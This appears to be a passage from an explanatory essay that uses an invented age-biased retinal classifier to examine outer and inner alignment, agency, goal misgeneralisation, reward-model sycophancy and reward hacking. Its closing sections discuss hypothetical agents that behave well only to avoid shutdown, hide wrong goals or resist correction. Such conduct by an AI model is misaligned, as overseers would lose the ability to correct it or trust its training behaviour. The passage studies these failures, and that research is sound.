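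A true optimisation error is possible too. If a network learns age first and the hospital stops training before it has learned the lesions, the loss could still fall and more training would help. How learning theory classifies the failure therefore depends on how it came about:

| What happened | Training loss | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| The network is too small to detect haemorrhages | Higher than a larger network would reach | Approximation |
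| The network memorised the exceptions | Near zero | Estimation |
| Training stopped before the network learned lesions | Could still fall | Optimisation |
| Age improves even the best rule for the hospital's patients | As low as possible without memorising | None of the three |

In this kind of failure, training has usually minimised the loss but still produced a rule the designers did not want. The fault then lies in the data, in an objective that gives young patients too little weight, or in how training arrived at one of several rules that fit equally well. Calling this an optimisation error is defensible, unless the term is taken to mean that training failed to minimise the loss.

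### Outer and inner alignment

In AI alignment research, Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, which means matching the base objective to what the programmers intend, from inner alignment, which means matching a mesa-optimiser's objective to the base objective. The age classifier has no mesa-objective, so its failure cannot be one of inner alignment under these definitions.

Whether the classifier's use of age is a failure of outer alignment depends on what counts as the objective and on how well the network can read lesions. If the objective includes the hospital's photographs, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose, and lesions are hard to read, then even perfect training gives a rule that uses age. In that case the objective does not match the hospital's intention, so the failure is one of outer alignment.

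If the network could detect every haemorrhage, the lesion rule would do best on this objective and would also be what the hospital wanted. The error would then come from training settling on a different rule, not from the objective. That resembles an inner alignment failure, but the network has no mesa-objective, so the error fits neither the inner nor the outer category.

Hubinger and colleagues also use broader terms that cover the age classifier's error. A system is robust if it still does well on its training objective outside the training environment. The "reward-result gap", a term they take from earlier work, is the difference between the reward used in training and the behavioural objective. They treat a mismatched mesa-objective as one cause of such a gap, and the age classifier has the same kind of gap from a different cause.

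Other writers use "misalignment" more loosely. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* applies the word "goal" even to image classifiers, while stating that this is shorthand. In one example, a military drone shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore them, and the child was wearing one. In the essay, only the second case counts as misalignment.

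By this standard, a classifier is misaligned if it reads age accurately but gives the wrong diagnosis because it relies on age. Distinguishing this from an inability to detect haemorrhages helps in choosing a fix. A network that cannot detect them may need sharper images or more layers, while one that detects them but bases its diagnosis on age needs different data or a different training method.

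A reader of the essay objected that this usage would count any departure from ideal behaviour as misalignment, including an ordinary software bug. The label could also lead people to think the age classifier would resist retraining, since the essay warns that systems may act to preserve their goals. The classifier has no way of doing this, so calling it misaligned is harmless as long as nobody infers that it does.

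### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

All this relies on a definition that requires looking inside the system, and some philosophers reject that requirement. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that a system has beliefs and desires in the full sense if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and in great detail. He called this the intentional stance, in contrast with the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts by assuming that a thing will do what its design requires. His examples for the intentional stance include chess computers, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". Dennett's earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) argued that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict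 it.

The design stance correctly predicts the hospital classifier's results most of the time, but it fails for the 28-year-old. The intentional stance predicts her result if we suppose either that the classifier wants to flag old eyes, or that it wants to flag diseased eyes and falsely believes that disease occurs only in old ones. Both accounts predict the same answers, so we can't tell from the classifier's behaviour which is right.

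Dennett readily grants desires to machines, but even on his view we need not say that the classifier wants old eyes. Under his rules, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its purpose, and we need a special explanation for any false belief. The classifier's purpose is to find disease, and the skewed photographs explain its false belief, so the rules favour describing it as a mistaken diagnostician.

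We can explain the classifier's error without attributing desires to it. Bennett points out in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and that we can explain this without treating 68 degrees as a goal. Similarly, if we know that the classifier's score rises with the apparent age of the eye, we can predict as much about it as we could by attributing desires to it. Attributing goals would add something if it let us correctly predict further behaviour, for instance that the classifier would respond to a blurred photograph by requesting a better one or checking the patient's date of birth, but the classifier does neither.

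### Whether the classifier would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for agents, which it defines as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse that can choose to go left or right on ice. The mouse reaches the side it chooses 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of cheese. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, choosing right gives a 30% chance and choosing left gives 70%. A mouse that learns of the change and switches sides passes the paper's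 test for being an agent.

A finished classifier fails the test for agency because it would not change its behaviour if its outputs had different effects. If the clinic changed its software so that patients labelled "healthy" went to the specialist and those labelled "diseased" went home, the classifier would still give every photograph the same label. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room, and about most models trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), whose behaviour is fixed once training ends.

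They add that the answer can change if one includes the process that created the system. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled the room. Likewise, the classifier together with its training program adapts when the hospital reweights its patients, because training then produces a rule that depends less on age. If this larger system has a goal, it is a low loss on the weighted photographs. Age is not the goal, because the reliance on age disappears once it no longer lowers that loss.

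Where to draw the boundary is a choice, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency requires such choices. They say an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt to its inputs. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if adapting only means giving different outputs for different inputs, but not if it means changing the response to the same input. The age classifier can therefore pass or fail the adaptation condition, depending on the definition. Stating the definition removes most of the disagreement, because nobody disputes that the classifier's scores vary with the photograph and that its weights stay the same.

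### Measuring how goal-directed it is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it tries to maximise some utility $U$ than by guessing at random. For a single yes-or-no decision, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{2}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}$$

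where $s$ is what the system observes, $d$ is its decision, and $\pi_\beta$ is a model of how something pursuing $U$ would decide. The number $\beta$ stands for competence, and at zero the model decides at random. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model predicts this with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

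The formula applies to a classifier that labels every old eye "diseased" and every young eye "healthy". Suppose the photographs plainly show which eyes are diseased, and the classifier is right for 80% of the hospital's patients and 50% of patients at a clinic where age and disease are unrelated.

| Utility the classifier might be maximising | Score at the hospital | Score at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
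| The patient's age | 0 | 0 |
| Correct labels | 0.19 | 0 |
| "Diseased" for the old, "healthy" for the young | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The values for the patient's age are zero because the classifier cannot affect that age, and a theorem in the paper shows that nothing can be goal-directed towards a quantity it cannot affect. In this precise sense, the classifier does not "optimise age".

The bottom row is the strongest argument for attributing a goal to the classifier. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might predict behaviour well even when the distribution changes, while spurious ones predict it only on a particular distribution. By that standard, labelling by age is a better candidate for the classifier's goal than labelling correctly.

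But the high score is easy to obtain. As MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, every deterministic rule gets the maximum score for a utility defined on its own outputs. A classifier that went by the camera would score 0.69 for labelling by camera. To avoid this, they measure goal-directedness towards variables other than the system's actions, such as what happens afterwards. If the clinic refers everyone labelled "diseased", the age classifier also scores 0.69 for sending old patients to the specialist. The score stays at 0.69 when the clinic reverses its referrals, because the measure gives the same value to a system that always achieves an outcome and one that always prevents it. Kenton and colleagues' test is more informative here, since it shows that the labels stay the same when the referrals change.

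In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, because one can describe a goal in many ways. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The same problem arises in Sharma's glaucoma audit, where high scores tended to go with both older age and poorer photographs. Either could be the goal, and choosing between them would take further experiments on how the score responds to each.

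*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it has been given, after estimating those abilities from smaller tasks. Most of the language models tested did not use their abilities fully. A classifier can also leave evidence unused. In Kina and Petersen's study, a network's features contained evidence of collapsed lungs that its scores did not reflect, because of how its weights combined those features. One could call that network poorly directed towards finding the disease, but unlike a language model, it receives only an image and no instruction stating a goal.

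*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a model that consistently fails may lack ability rather than goals. It therefore also examines the model's internal activations for information about its surroundings and for multi-step plans. The same examination of the age classifier would find information about age, as the encoding tests did in real networks. It would find no multi-step plans, because the classifier's task ends with a single score.

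Two other papers count against treating the classifier as an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular and that one has to look at the mechanism. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale of purpose whose lowest level is purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal. That level describes the classifier well.

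### Whether internal search is the right criterion

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the definition of a mesa-optimiser. They assume that a system with internal search will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one.

Search may not be enough to make a classifier an agent. Suppose a different retinal classifier compares each new photograph with thousands of stored ones and reports the label of the closest match. It searches for the highest similarity score, so it arguably meets the definition. If most of the old eyes in its store are diseased and most of the young ones healthy, it could still mislabel the 28-year-old. But it would be no more of an agent than the original classifier, because its search ends with a label and does not evaluate what the label leads to.

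A system may not need search to steer towards a result either. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, behaved as if it were trying to win. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger guessed that it relied mostly on a large collection of heuristics, with little internal search. If so, a system can do this over thousands of moves without being a mesa-optimiser, and a definition based on search would exclude it.

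*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, other things being equal. Such an agent needs a lasting internal state to keep track of that preference. A chess program that prefers winning to losing meets this definition. The age classifier is closer to a language model trained only to reproduce the distribution of human text, which does not meet it. Training fitted the classifier to the labels that came with the photographs and gave it no preference about what happens to the patients.

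Even if an agent does not have to search, the classifier is not an agent. Each of OpenAI Five's moves changed the state of the game, and its next move depended on the new state. The classifier scores one photograph at a time, and its score for one patient does not affect how it scores the next.

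## The same gap in other training objectives

The age classifier's failure does not depend on anything peculiar to eyes, and similar failures occur in systems that do act on their surroundings. Several steps lie between what designers want and what a trained system does:

$$\text{intended goal} \;\to\; \text{label or reward} \;\to\; \text{loss} \;\to\; \text{learned rule}$$

Designers choose a label or reward to stand for the goal, then a loss that scores the system's outputs against it. In the invented hospital, every label was correct and the loss was standard, so the problem came from the choice of photographs and the rule the system learned. Other systems have failed at other steps.

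### Cost as a label for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to rank patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software computed a risk score from a year of insurance claims, including age, diagnoses and costs but not race. It automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

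The goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the label was the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health.

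The scores could be accurate for cost and biased for health because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White one to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. To estimate the effect of the bias, they simulated replacing White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

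A larger dataset would not have solved this problem, because even a perfect predictor of cost would have ranked the patients much the same way. Testing on held-out patients would not have revealed it either, because that only compares predictions with the label.

The researchers trained new models the same way on different labels and compared the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The number of conditions is also a proxy. It ignores severity, and people who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

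Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level.

Other products probably had the same problem, because the industry usually used cost as the label. After the study came out, the researchers offered to help remove bias from other health care algorithms for free, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

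### Priorities built into the loss

Even with the right label, developers have to decide how much each kind of error should count. Missing a case of pneumonia is more dangerous than raising a false alarm, and if doctors consider it 99 times as bad, developers can give pneumonia cases 99 times the weight in the loss. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that this can work less well than training with the ordinary loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards, even when the results are scored by the weighted loss.

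Their explanation separates two tasks. A classifier has to learn how likely the disease is from the image, and it has to choose what to report given that likelihood. Suppose the image supports a probability $q$ of pneumonia. With weights of 99 to 1, the report that minimises the expected weighted loss is

$$p = \frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

which multiplies the odds of disease by 99. A patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia gets a report of 92%, and one with a 90% chance gets 99.9%. That is suitably cautious as a choice. But the two reports are now so close that the loss gives the network little reason to learn to tell these patients apart.

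Suppose half the patients have pneumonia, and the network learns to divide them into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance of disease and one with a 90% chance. This lowers the ordinary loss by 53%, from 0.69 to 0.33. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have the same 99 to 1 ratio and an average of 1, it lowers the weighted loss by only 31%, from 0.056 to 0.039. Autor and colleagues argue that making both weights larger would not help, because developers would have to take correspondingly smaller training steps.

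The researchers tested both approaches on chest X-rays and on everyday images, giving one class 99 times the weight of any other. The table shows averages over five runs. Lower is better for the weighted loss, and higher is better for the quality of the final classifications, which is measured with the same weights.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Quality, weighted training | Quality, adjusted afterwards |
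|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (cloudy areas in the lungs) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cats, everyday images | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |

For pneumonia, all five adjusted runs had a lower weighted loss than the best run of weighted training. The benefit for final classifications was smaller, and absent for two of the conditions. Without the adjustment, ordinary training did worse than weighted training.

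The weights matched the doctors' priorities, and a network that learned everything the images could reveal would do equally well either way. The loss was a poor guide only because the network learned imperfectly. The weakened incentive may not be the whole explanation, because uneven weights also make training depend on fewer images, as they did when the invented hospital reweighted its patients. Autor and colleagues discount this kind of statistical explanation, arguing that if it were right, ordinary training would do better even without the adjustment. That argument is not decisive, since unadjusted predictions don't take the doctors' priorities into account at all.

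### An agent that runs past the coin

The age classifier fails at the remaining step, from loss to learned rule, when lesions are plainly visible. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example of this failure in an agent. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random positions, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally passing the coin on the way.

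The agent was correctly rewarded for reaching the coin, not for reaching the end of the level. But in the training levels the coin was always at the end, so a rule for reaching either one earned the same reward.

A count of coins would have hidden much of the failure, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

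"Run to the end" may not describe the learned rule exactly either. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, it continued through to the right. Their system also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. The part of the system that chose actions had thus learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the wall". Both rules fitted the training levels perfectly.

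Varying the training levels largely removed the problem, and misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2% of them had randomly placed coins. The invented hospital had far more exceptions, one patient in five, but the best rule for its data still used age because the worked example assumed a network that often misread lesions. A coin is easy to see, so once a few levels separate it from the wall, a rule based on the coin earns more reward. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in one corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

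### Defining goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or behaves at random. Their formal test compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent is pursuing some reward with its probability if the agent is a device following a fixed program. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation when the reward is low and the path is more probable under the first assumption. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a reward, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify what counts as low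 reward.

Shah and colleagues give a broader definition that requires neither rewards nor an agent. A model misgeneralises its goal if it is capable of the intended task but, in a new situation, its behaviour fits a different goal. They count a model as capable if a little more training or a different prompt would get it to do the task. In one example, they gave a language model ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. In another, an agent trained alongside a bot that visited coloured spheres in the correct order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the penalties.

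Many of these cases were built to fail, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so they say little about how common the problem is. More recent work tries to predict what agents will do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, and fitted a score $s$ for each object so that

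$$P(\text{agent reaches } A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

For 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the fitted scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

Agents also retained a tendency to approach features of their first object after training on a second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents relied on it more and learned less about the new one. Learning about age can suppress learning about lesions in a similar way. Shape generally had more influence than colour, but Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem instead of a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent follows therefore seems to depend on details of the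 network and the images.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a remedy similar to the worst-group training described earlier. It concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. The paper also confirms that agents that fail at the intended goal still do well on the proxy, although training never used the proxy as a reward, so their failure is not simple incompetence.

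### Length and agreement in reward models

Developers of language models face a harder version of the same problem, because they have no formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Any shortcut the reward model has learned becomes part of the language model's training objective.

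In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a standard ranking. To measure agreement with users, they selected questions that each model could answer correctly and added a user's suggested answer to each. The table shows how often each model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
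|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

Ideally the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. DeBERTa agreed with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong. The AllenAI model agreed almost every time users were right, but it also agreed with 58% of wrong suggestions, so much of its success could come from agreement alone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also found that, for a substantial share of questions containing a misconception, answers that agreed with it got a higher average reward than answers that corrected it.

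Reward models can be biased towards either long or short answers. Using school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a correct one padded to about 477. DeBERTa could not distinguish the correct answer from the incorrect one when their lengths were similar, but usually chose the padded answer. Several newer models sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Reward models can also favour exclamation marks and bold text, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026).

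Fein and colleagues removed the direction associated with length from the reward models' features, much as Sharma removed age from retinal features. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 in DeBERTa, and average accuracy across the five models hardly changed. The same method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage, presumably because the features for agreement overlap with those for correctness.

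Suppressing one proxy can also strengthen another, as it did in the knee X-ray networks. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for every word or part of a word in its answers. The answers became shorter but expressed more confidence. The model also answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause.

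Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed collection of answers can always distinguish a successful correction of a reward model from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The language model may later produce answers unlike any in the collection. A tester has to examine those new answers and measure several possible proxies at once. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers reviewed included this evidence.

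### What happens when a system searches for high scores

Economists and AI researchers call the general problem Goodhart's law. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law affects a fixed classifier differently from a system that searches for high scores.

Suppose a reward model scores nearly every answer at its true quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One answer in a thousand is worthless but contains a phrase that earns it a score of 2. Someone who scores answers as they arrive will be wrong about one in a thousand. Someone who generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score will be wrong whenever the batch contains a flawed answer:

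| Answers compared | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The reward model is the same in every row. A moderate search improves the answers, because a high score usually means high quality. A longer search mostly finds answers that the reward model overrates, and the score keeps rising while the quality collapses.

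*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats an answer's score as its true quality plus an error. If extremely good answers are more common than extremely large errors, searching harder for high-scoring answers continues to help. As large errors become relatively more common, searching harder first stops helping and then becomes harmful.

Experiments that train language models on a proxy reward have found that the true reward can rise and then fall, or not improve at all. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then declined. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model for legal reasoning trained on a proxy reward tied to surface features of its answers. The proxy reward climbed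 from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

Training the age classifier is also a search, but the classifier's predictions don't change the photographs. A language model in this kind of training produces the answers that the reward model scores, so training can lead it towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Once the classifier is trained, its error rate changes only if the patients or the photographs change. People could still turn its score into a target. For instance, if an insurer paid a clinic for every "healthy" result, staff could retake each photograph until the classifier gave one.

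Unlike a system that scores highly by exploiting a flawed reward, the CoinRun agent had a correct reward and scored badly on it when it ran past the coin.

### What the classifier implies about agents

Shah and colleagues treat shortcuts in image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralisation. Their examples include a classifier that detected snow instead of wolves and the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals. On this view, the age classifier is a simple instance of a problem that could be dangerous in a capable agent.

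The best argument for that view is that correct feedback does not determine what a system learns, because it cannot favour the intended rule over another that does equally well in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this for agents. When the training environment is compatible with two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a system that behaves well only to avoid being shut down, much like the strawberry-throwing robot that plans ahead. It would behave exactly like the intended system in training, so the designers could not tell from good training results which one they had.

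Making a system more capable does not necessarily close the gap between its proxy and the intended goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased estimate of reward. Improving its model of the world would make it better at reaching the wrong goal. The retinopathy classifier, by contrast, relies less on age as it gets better at reading lesions.

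The opposing argument is that the classifier shows only an ordinary failure to generalise, and that calling its rule a goal assumes what is in dispute. Much of the support for this comes from researchers who study agents. Langosco and colleagues restrict their definition to reinforcement learning, partly because it is hard to separate failures of capability from failures of goal in a classifier. They also state that their experiments do not demonstrate an agent with an internal search for its own objective. The fear about advanced agents is that they would pursue a wrong goal across many situations, plan towards it and perhaps resist correction, and a classifier does none of these. More varied training data also largely fixed the CoinRun agent, just as balanced data can fix a classifier.

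Some classifiers that use a shortcut do not meet Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to be capable of the intended task. Retraining the last layer, described earlier as a remedy, is also a practical way to test for this capability. If a small balanced set of photographs is enough to make the network diagnose young patients correctly, it had the capability and was not using it. If its features contain no information about haemorrhages, it lacked the capability.

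The classifier shows that training with correct labels can produce an unintended rule and that a test on similar data can miss it, which supports one part of the argument about agents. It provides no evidence that a trained system will plan towards an unintended goal or hide it. It also can't show how likely such goals are, because training does not choose at random among the rules that fit the data. A classifier can learn age instead of lesions because age is easier to learn, but nobody has shown that a deceptive goal would be easier to learn than an honest one.

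Evidence on those points has to come from agents. Brown and Young's results are modest evidence, since their agents behaved consistently in situations that training had not covered. But going to one object more often than another in a small maze requires no deception and little planning. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring how common the problem is by changing features that never varied in training, one at a time, and counting how often an agent then pursues the wrong goal.
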